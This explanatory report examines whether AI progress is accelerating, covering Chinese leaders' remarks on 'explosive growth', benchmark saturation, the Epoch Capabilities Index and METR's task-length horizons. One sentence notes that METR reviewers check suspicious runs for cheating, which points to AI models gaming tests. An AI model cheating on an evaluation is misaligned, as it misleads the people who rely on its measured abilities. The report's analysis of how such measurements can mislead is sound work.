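# Has AI reached a stage of explosive growth? The evidence for and against accelerating progress

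## What Wang Yi said, and three things "explosive growth" can mean

Researchers, companies and governments have argued about the pace of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) since chatbots reached a mass public in late 2022. Most of the argument concerns large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that now write prose and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Several measures, including company spending on these models and the amount of text users have them process, have multiplied within a year or two. It is harder to say whether progress is merely fast, is getting faster, or has begun to drive further progress. People who call the growth "explosive" often don't say which they mean.

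On 7 March 2024, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of "explosive growth" in AI without specifying what he meant by it. Other Chinese leaders have since said similar things about different subjects.

### The press conference of 7 March 2024

Wang was meeting reporters during the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and took questions on a wide range of foreign policy issues. A reporter from Phoenix TV, a Hong Kong broadcaster, asked about AI. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official English transcript, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2024), the reporter says that proposals for governing AI were appearing one after another and asks for China's position on cooperation between major countries. Lin's report for the China Review News Agency, *王毅：人工智能有三確保 任何國家不應掉隊*, gives a longer version, in which the reporter also asks how to keep AI on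 a course that benefits human civilisation. Neither version includes a question about how fast AI is moving.

Wang began, "Artificial intelligence is now at a crucial stage of explosive growth." In the transcript that Fujian Daily (2024) printed the next day, the Chinese phrase is 爆发式发展的关键阶段. Its noun, *fazhan*, means "development"; Chinese has a separate word, *zengzhang*, for growth. A Chinese listener therefore heard something closer to "the critical stage of explosive development", without the suggestion of a measurable growth rate that "explosive growth" carries in English. Wang had used the same adjective earlier that morning, when he said that new kinds of demand and business were emerging "explosively" in China's home market. He seems to have used it for things that arrive quickly and in large numbers, and there is little reason to think he had a particular growth curve in mind.

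He cited no data on AI, though he gave figures on other subjects, such as China's 5.2 per cent economic growth in 2023 and its US$240 billion in trade with Russia.

The rest of Wang's answer was about policy. He asked for equal weight on development and security, and compared AI to a vehicle whose brakes the driver should check before setting off. He referred to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had put forward in October 2023, and named three principles: AI should be a force for good, it should be safe and stay under human control, and its benefits should be fairly shared. Under the third principle, he proposed an international AI governance institution within the United Nations. He then attacked attempts to build a "small yard, high fence" in AI. Caixin's *Foreign Minister Says Beijing Ready to Work With Other Countries on AI* (2024) explains that phrase as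 Washington's strategy of restricting China's access to certain technologies. Finally, he announced a draft resolution for the UN General Assembly on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. *推动普惠发展，弥合智能鸿沟* (Wang, 2024), a speech to a UN meeting that September, reported that the Assembly had adopted the resolution in July with 143 member states as co-sponsors.

So Wang was making a diplomatic case for governance, with explosive growth as its premise. The ministry's press office seems to have seen it that way, since the full title of its separate summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024), lists the three principles and leaves out growth. The headline of People's Daily Online's *王毅谈人工智能全球治理* (2024) does the same. The premise may be true, but Wang's statement is almost no evidence of how fast AI is progressing.

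### The same language in later speeches

Premier Li Qiang came closest to Wang's English wording. In *Address by H.E. Li Qiang Premier of the State Council* (Li, 2026), a speech at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian on 24 June, he said that "the artificial intelligence sector has seen explosive growth". He was reviewing China's economy in the first half of the year, so he meant China's AI sector. Unlike Wang, he gave a measure, the daily use of tokens, which are the fragments of words that language models read and write. The official versions differ on the number. In the ministry's English text, daily use had reached "several hundred trillion" tokens by the end of May and ranked first in the world. *China's AI sector sees "explosive growth"* (2026), a report of the same speech by the state news agency Xinhua, gives more than one hundred trillion and a rank "among the highest".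 The two versions can both be true if read generously, but they don't provide enough information to calculate a growth rate.

Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that the world had entered "an unprecedented period of active innovation on AI technologies" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). The English-language Chinese news service ECNS (2026) worded this as an "unprecedentedly vigorous period of innovation". The bilingual text *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) gives the Chinese term as 活跃期, an "active period". A March 2024 brief from the China Development Research Foundation, *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), on a speech by a vice-minister of science, had already described AI innovation worldwide as exceptionally active. Five days after Xi's speech, a Xinhua feature (2026) repeated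 his sentence without quotation marks, as its own description of the world.

"Active" describes how much is going on, such as the number of laboratories, launches and firms. It doesn't indicate how much the models are improving. Two other remarks are closer to claims about speed, though both are about technology in general. Xi said in the same passage that the technological and industrial revolution was advancing "at a faster pace", and Li said in Dalian that technology had never before advanced so fast. Xi (2026) used "at a faster pace" again in a November speech to business leaders, *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific*, to describe breakthroughs in emerging technologies.

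Wang spoke of the technology, Li of one country's industry, and Xi of innovation across the world. Any one of these can grow quickly without the others. China's AI industry could boom by deploying models more widely, even if the models had stopped improving, and a leap in capability at two or three American laboratories might not affect most of the world's firms for years.

The speeches were all meant to make a case for AI governance. Five specialists discussed Xi's address in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina. They wrote about loss of control, open-source models and China's bid to lead a new international organisation, but none of them addressed his sentence on the pace of innovation. Wang was still making the governance argument on 23 October 2026, when he said that China and the United States had the capability and the responsibility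 to develop and govern AI together, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

### AI in March 2024

When Wang gave his answer, GPT-4, the OpenAI model that had set the standard for the field, was one week short of a year old. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models and reported that the largest beat GPT-4 on most of the usual tests. These models answered more or less directly, without a long reasoning process first. Developers had not yet released reasoning models, which are trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released a preview of its first, o1, that September. People used AI mainly for conversation, drafting and completing lines of code, and seldom left a model to work alone for long. An observer could reasonably have argued the opposite of Wang's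 claim, because despite the money and attention going into AI, the best public models were only modestly better than one that was a year old.

### Three readings

The most modest meaning of "explosive growth" is fast growth, in which a quantity rises by a large factor each year. That factor may stay the same for a decade.

Acceleration is a stronger claim. It means that the growth rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. An economy whose growth goes from 1 to 2 per cent a year has accelerated, though it still grows slowly, and very fast growth can continue at a constant rate.

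The third reading is self-sustaining acceleration, often called an intelligence explosion. It means that AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Whether that can happen depends roughly on whether AI's help grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Acceleration alone does not show that it is happening, because a company that hires twice as many researchers and buys ten times as many chips may well progress faster without any help from AI.

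A numerical example shows how the first two meanings differ. A quantity that doubles every *T* months grows in a year by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*T*. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of 7 months and 8 for a doubling time of 4 months. Growth at either rate is fast, but it accelerates only if the doubling time shortens, as it would in going from 7 months to 4. The table follows three such quantities, each starting at 1.

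| Months elapsed | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months until month 28, then every 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 28 | 16 | 128 | 16 |
| 56 | 256 | 16,384 | 2,048 |

The quantity in the last column accelerates once, at month 28, and then grows steadily at the faster rate. A comparison of its first and second halves would show an acceleration, even though the acceleration is over. Disputes about AI often depend on whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

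### Reading the charts

On an ordinary chart, where each step up the axis adds the same amount, every quantity in the table seems to explode near the right-hand edge. The quantity that doubles every 7 months, for example, reaches 256 in month 56, and half of that height comes in the last 7 months. If the chart stopped at month 28, the line would end at 16, and half of its height would again come in the last 7 months. Steady exponential growth looks as if it has just begun to explode wherever the chart ends, so this appearance is not evidence that the present moment is unusual.

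Analysts therefore prefer a logarithmic chart, on which each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, such as from 1 to 10 to 100. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter. The line bends upward when growth accelerates and downward when growth slows in relative terms, which can happen while the yearly increases are still getting larger. If a firm's yearly sales go from 100 to 200, then to 350, then to 550, it adds more each year, but its growth factor falls from 2 to 1.75 to about 1.6.

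Some measures of AI are index scores with no natural zero, which cannot meaningfully double, any more than a temperature in Celsius can. Progress on such a score is accelerating if the number of points gained per year goes up.

### Why the measures move at different speeds

Capability, investment, adoption and economic effect are linked, but they can grow at very different rates. Suppose that every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adds ten points to a model's score on some test. If companies then increase that computing power tenfold each year, it grows exponentially, but the score rises by only ten points a year until it levels off near the maximum of 100. Growth would look explosive if measured by spending, but not if measured by test scores.

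Adoption depends on prices, habits and rules as much as on what models can do. Use can soar without any gain in capability because a model becomes cheaper or comes built into a phone. A hospital or bank may need years to change its procedures and settle who is liable before it uses a model that already exists. Measured use also depends on the unit chosen, because one program that works on a task for an hour can consume more tokens than many short conversations.

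Economic effects tend to come last because even a booming sector can be a small share of the economy. Just before his remark on explosive growth, Li said that China's economy, at about 140 trillion yuan, grew 5 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Xi put the core industries of the "smart economy" at 1 trillion yuan or more. Even if that trillion were all value added, which is a generous assumption, it would make up about 0.7 per cent of the economy, and doubling it within a year would add about 0.7 of a percentage point to growth. This calculation leaves out AI's effect on other industries, but it shows how a sector can boom while the whole economy grows at much the same rate as before.

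### What would count against each reading

The claim of fast growth fails for any measure that stays nearly flat for a year or more while it still has room to rise. Flat scores don't count against the claim on a test where the best models already score 98 out of 100, because those scores will level off however much the models improve.

Judging whether growth is accelerating requires at least three measurements, because two give only an average rate. According to People's Daily Online's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026), China's daily token use rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. That roughly 1,400-fold increase is fast, but without a figure in between, we can't tell whether growth was speeding up or slowing down. Steady or lengthening doubling times would be evidence against acceleration, as would an upward bend that disappears when analysts use a different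 test or leave out a single model.

Evidence against self-sustaining acceleration is harder to find. Such evidence would include AI tools saving researchers little time, or progress slowing as soon as companies stopped adding chips and staff. A steady trend is only weak evidence against it, because AI's help could be making up for problems that are getting harder. An upward bend in the trend is equally weak support if investment began growing faster at the same time. A clean test would be to freeze a laboratory's staff and computing power for several years and see whether its progress still sped up. No company is likely to try this, so both sides have to rely on estimates of how much AI contributes to research and how quickly that contribution is growing.

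## Benchmark scores and combined capability indices

Most claims about how capable AI models have become are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A tester runs the model inside a program called a harness, which presents each task, gives the model certain tools and collects its answer. The tester then compares the answers with a key, or runs automatic checks on them, and reports the percentage that pass. The same model will get a different score if the tester changes the tasks, the harness or the amount of computation the model may use for each answer.

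### Why a single test cannot show acceleration

On a benchmark scored as a percentage, the lowest score to expect is zero, or about 25 per cent if a model can guess among four options. The highest is 100 per cent, or somewhat less if the answer key contains mistakes. As models improve, their scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve between these limits. While a test is far too hard for the models, even large improvements barely raise their scores. Scores then climb quickly, and flatten once only the hardest tasks remain.

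Suppose five successive models improve by equal steps and score 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 per cent on a test. The gains are 10, 38, 38 and 10 points. Someone who saw only the first three scores would think progress was accelerating, and someone who saw only the last three would think it was slowing, although the models improved at the same pace throughout.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5 per cent to 97.6 per cent in 14 months. The tier is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark maintained by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the higher score in September 2026. It also reports that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models score too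 close to the maximum for it to measure further progress. The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) presents a corrected set of 43 problems, issued in June 2026 as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. A model gets no credit for solving a problem whose official answer is wrong, so the corrections may explain part of the rise. They can't explain most of it, because a perfect model would have scored 58 per cent on the original Tier 4 even if 42 per cent of its problems had been unsolvable.

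The harness can matter as much as the tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of tests in which a model has to work out unfamiliar rules. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that models scored under 5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at its launch in 2025, while people succeeded in 62 per cent of 13,405 recorded attempts. When the foundation launched its successor in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent on 24 July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

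Even on the standard harness, ARC-AGI-3 scores rose by 30 points in four months and then by more than 30 in six weeks. This looks like a sharp acceleration, but the starting score of 0.5 per cent lies at the very bottom of an S-curve. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures, turn an S-curve of the usual shape into a straight line. In log-odds, the score rose by about 4.5 units in the first interval and 1.4 in the second, or roughly one unit a month in both. Three scores from two companies can't establish a steady trend either, but they show how easily the curve's shape can be mistaken for a change of pace.

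At least one security test can no longer measure further progress either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score for the model on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor scored 78.5 per cent.

Some writers treat the speed at which models saturate tests as evidence of acceleration. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, calls the timeline of benchmark evolution "an indirect indicator of accelerating AI capabilities". But steady progress would also saturate one test after another, and how long each test lasts depends on how hard it is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that several tests saturating in quick succession may mislead, because nobody knows in advance how difficult the tests are relative to one another. They therefore estimated the difficulty of the tests and the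 ability of the models together.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many tests

The result is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Three of the five researchers worked at Epoch and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work.

They assign each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The expected score is σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope is steep when the tasks are about equally hard, because models then go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all within a narrow range of ability. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The search doesn't use release dates or computing power, so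 any trend over time comes from the scores.

For example, models A and B might have taken both an easy test and a hard one, while model C took only the hard one.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 12% |
| Model B | 95% | 50% |
| Model C | not tested | 88% |

Setting the easy test's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1 fixes the scale. Each model's ability is then the log-odds of its score on that test, which is about 1 for A and 3 for B. On the hard test, the log-odds are −2 for A and 0 for B. Both the log-odds and ability rise by 2 from A to B, so the hard test's slope is also 1. Model B scores 50 per cent on the hard test, so the test's difficulty equals B's ability, 3. Model C's score of 88 per cent on the hard test corresponds to log-odds of 2, so its ability is 3 + 2 = 5.

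C is as far ahead of B as B is of A, and on the hard test each gap is 38 points. On the easy test, C would probably score just over 99 per cent, only 4 points above B, so anyone relying on that test would have missed most of the improvement. The hard test can extend the scale because A and B took both tests. If no model had taken both, we couldn't place C relative to A.

With real data the numbers never agree exactly, so Ho and colleagues chose the values that minimised the squared errors. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, keeping only models with results on at least four. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests and others from outside sources with varying set-ups. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted values explained 71 per cent of the variation on average. Several Claude models did better than predicted at coding and worse at a test involving images,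 while Gemini models showed the opposite tendency, so one number per model leaves out real differences in what each is good at.

### What a point on the index means

Epoch AI sets its published scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025. These two numbers are arbitrary, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI notes, for example, that eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

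This makes it hard to say whether a straight line on the index represents linear or exponential progress. In the invented example, the models' abilities rise in equal steps from 1 to 3 to 5. On the hard test, the same models' ratio of successes to failures grows exponentially, from about 0.14 to 1 to 7.4, multiplying by more than seven each time. Their success rates on that test, 12%, 50% and 88%, would soon level off.

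Ho and colleagues also compared ability with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. In their fit, the frontier's steady yearly gain in ability corresponds to task length growing about 7.6-fold each year. An upward bend in the ECI would then mean faster-than-exponential growth in task length. Whether that counts as an explosion depends on whether the reader measures progress by index score or by task length.

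A forum post, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, objects that the intervals on the ECI come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. An IQ step from 115 to 130 need not represent the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. Stretching the upper part of the ECI scale would make recent progress look steeper, and compressing it would make progress look flatter, so claims of acceleration depend on these assumptions. The S-curve model at least gives the scale a defined meaning, because equal distances correspond to equal changes in log-odds on any given test, in proportion to that test's slope.

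### The break in April 2024

When Wang Yi spoke of explosive growth in March 2024, the ECI frontier had hardly moved for a year. In a table that Epoch AI updated in 2026, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126.2, and Claude 3 Opus, which held the record when Wang spoke, scores 126.5.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90 per cent acceleration in April 2024. Epoch took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and picked out the 17 that had set a new record. It fitted two straight lines that met at a break, tried 5,000 possible dates for the break, and chose the one that gave the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85, which is slightly lower than the headline figure implies.

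Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch used standard statistical measures that penalise the extra flexibility, and these still favoured the break. Epoch also resampled the records 2,000 times, drawing from them at random with replacement, and the broken line scored better in 80 or 90 per cent of the samples, depending on the measure. But 17 records are too few to determine the break's size or date precisely. The 90 per cent interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The best estimate falls a month after Wang's remark, but the interval is too wide to tell whether he spoke before or after the change.

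An earlier search by Ho and colleagues also put the break in April 2024, with a speed-up of 1.95 times, just below the threshold of 2 times they had set for detecting an acceleration. When they ran their detector on simulated data in which progress was perfectly steady, it gave a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to look further.

Some of the break may be the end of a lull, judging by Epoch AI's older scores. From December 2021 to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the best score rose by about 17 points, or 13 a year, which is not far below the pace after the break. It then rose by less than one point in the following year, and that flat year is a large part of why the average before April 2024 is low. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so this doesn't overturn the finding, but fast progress interrupted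 by a pause is hard to rule out.

### Were reasoning models the cause?

Epoch's preferred explanation is the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the explanation on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, including a straight line, an exponential and a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted the results of later models. On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times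 as fast. Several curves that keep bending upward predicted nearly as well, so the comparison supports an acceleration but doesn't establish its shape.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not been training their models for these conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend harder to detect.

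The timing fits this explanation poorly, because the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out five months after the estimated break. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* makes the same objection about the time horizon, where the faster trend also seems to start in early 2024 and includes several models without built-in reasoning. Non-reasoning models also improved faster on the ECI. Epoch AI gives them an average gain of 6 points a year, but its table shows that their best score rose by 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025, after barely moving the year before.

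The interval for the date of the break is wide, so the break may have come later. Epoch AI's research summary, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single break. Reasoning models probably account for much of the speed-up, especially the jump late in 2024, but developers were changing several things at once and the ECI cannot separate their effects.

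If this explanation is right, it supports the second reading of "explosive growth" (acceleration) more than the third (AI driving its own progress). A new training method can speed up progress once without making it keep accelerating.

### Progress in 2026 and the dispute over Mythos Preview

Epoch AI describes the index's frontier since September 2024 as a straight line rising by 14 points a year, which would mean it has not accelerated further since then. The scores below come from Epoch AI's table, and the last column is calculated from them.

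| Record model | Release | ECI | Points per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 15 |

The burst came in 2024. Progress was slightly faster in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, but by little more than one point over six months, and Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about three points either way. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model, released in September, at 167, about two points above a line rising by 14 a year from GPT-5. This could be the start of another acceleration, but a gap of that size is well within the noise.

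The strongest claim of a new acceleration concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Todd's newsletter post from that spring, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, set out the dispute. Epoch had not scored the model, but on Anthropic's own version of the index, it represented about six months of progress in two. Outsiders who converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch's scale got about 161, which was roughly on trend.

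Todd guessed that the two indices gave different weight to coding and to long tasks. A reader replied under the post that both charts used the same Anthropic data, and that the conversion only allowed Mythos to be compared with other companies' models. That resolves much of the disagreement. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155 in Epoch's table, so a score of 161 for Mythos would be a gain of about six points in two months, compared with a little over two points on trend. That was a jump for Anthropic but not much of one for the field, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 158.6 in March, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 on 23 April. Todd had also heard that Anthropic anchored its scale to the wrong release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the converted score may be slightly too high.

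Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a much bigger model, and a company can't enlarge its models at that rate for long. He doubted that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research enough to explain the result. He proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. On this index, the faster pace did not continue. Claude Fable 5, released two months later, scored only about 1.5 points above the estimate for Mythos, and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July.

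A model can still make a large advance in one field while its average gain is ordinary. An analysis of software security in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The public index also leaves out models that companies keep internal, which is one reason METR used Anthropic's version, the AECI, in an assessment of Anthropic that Globaia dates to November 2026.

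### Faulty, leaked and easily scored tasks

An index built from benchmarks inherits their faults. SWE-bench Verified, for example, asks models to repair real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems, 27.6 per cent of the set, that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, and OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. On the faulty problems, about 16 per cent of the whole set, a model that wrote sound repairs would lose marks, while one that remembered the expected repair could pass.

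Margondai and colleagues collect further signs of memorisation. Models given only a description of a bug identified the file containing it far more often in the software projects SWE-bench draws on than in other projects. Leaked solutions and weak tests may have inflated success rates several times over.

This is good reason to distrust the level of a score, but inflation could create an acceleration only if it grew faster after early 2024. That is possible, since developers increasingly train models on tasks that resemble the tests. The forum post that compared the ECI to IQ suggests that a shared measurement artefact of this kind could explain why both the ECI and the time horizon sped up in 2024. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

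Newly written tests provide some check on memorisation. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, its Gemini Deep Think scored 35 on a new set of problems, working in ordinary language within the human time limit. Margondai and colleagues give weight to that result because the organisers certified it. Memorised answers can't explain it, so at least some of the improvement is real.

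It is still an improvement in mathematics, where a computer or a marker can check the answers. Epoch AI acknowledges that the measures on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning for this reason. Work that is harder to grade may not have sped up as much. Physical work is further behind. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks. The 2024 break is decent evidence that AI began improving faster at tasks with checkable answers, but it is weak evidence about other tasks.

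### The argument from falling MMLU gains

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that progress has been running into diminishing returns. The yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 16,000 questions on academic and professional subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Over roughly the same period, he writes, annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

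The gains had to shrink because the best models now score above 90 per cent. A model that goes from 44 to 60.1 per cent gains 16.1 points and eliminates 29 per cent of its errors, while one that goes from 88 to 91.6 per cent gains 3.6 points and eliminates 30 per cent. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5 per cent of MMLU's answers are wrong, which would put the realistic maximum near 93.5 per cent. The later model would then have eliminated about two-thirds of the errors it could avoid, and the earlier one about a third. The starting scores are illustrative, but they show that the fall from 16.1 to 3.6 points is not evidence of a slowdown.

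El Louadi also charts progress from 2012 to 2025 as a line with no upward bend. He calculated the line from the growth of training compute using a known scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from the resources used to train it. The line therefore can't show whether models have improved faster than the formula predicts.

His point about cost is stronger. Ho and colleagues found that ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so steady progress on the index is compatible with rapidly rising spending, and with his view that companies are buying that progress. Better methods also contribute. Ho and colleagues estimate that ability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed, compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. Their range for the fixed-compute figure is 0.1 to 0.5, so better methods could account for anything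 from a small part of the progress to nearly all of it.

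## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, introduced a measure of AI ability in minutes and hours in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a time horizon can meaningfully double. METR's chart of these horizons is among the best-known evidence that AI is accelerating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thinks the chart has contributed a lot to the impression that progress sped up in early 2026.

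### How METR calculates a horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the task set METR used for most of 2026, contains 228 tasks. Sixty-six are short steps in software work, some of which take a person about a second. Another 157 come from software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The other five are machine-learning research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours each.

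To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to do it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. If METR has no time from a successful human attempt, a researcher usually estimates the task's length.

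The model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, in a harness that limits how much text it may produce. METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

Finally, METR fits an S-curve to the model's success rates. METR (2026) set out the formula in a March review of its statistics. With logarithms to base 2, it is:

success probability = σ(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

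Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch uses for its index. The slope, *β*, is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The fitted values of *h* and *β* are those that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 60 minutes, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. A 30-minute task is half as long as the horizon, so the log-odds are 0.6 and the model should succeed 65 per cent of the time. On a two-hour task, it should succeed 35 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent success rate means four successes for every failure, or log-odds of about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80 per cent horizon is about one-fifth of the 50 per cent horizon, or about 12 minutes.

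For some real models, the success rate falls even more slowly as tasks get longer. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, ten times its 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes.

A horizon measures how hard a task is rather than how long the model works on it. When models complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

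### Results since GPT-4

METR (2026) published most of the values below in January with Time Horizon 1.1. Lee gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, and the last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min |
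| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 3–10 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32–106 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h | 1.2–3.4 h |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 h | 2–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 h | 2.8–12 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5–66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5–55 h |

When Wang Yi spoke in March 2024, the horizon of OpenAI's best model had barely changed for a year. The best models' horizon then rose twelvefold in nine months, from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and twelvefold again over the following year, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The acceleration came in 2024, as it did on Epoch's index. Since then, the horizon has doubled roughly every three months, with no clear sign that the doubling time is getting shorter.

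### How fast is the horizon doubling?

The doubling time depends on which models the trend line includes. METR's January release gives doubling times for three periods, each calculated with the original set of tasks and with version 1.1. The last column converts the version 1.1 doubling times into yearly growth.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
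|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so both trends since 2019 use the old estimates for those models.

Doubling times get shorter as the starting date moves forward, as they would if progress were accelerating. But the trend line since 2024 starts at the end of a flat year, and this low starting point makes it steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, gives a lower growth rate of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

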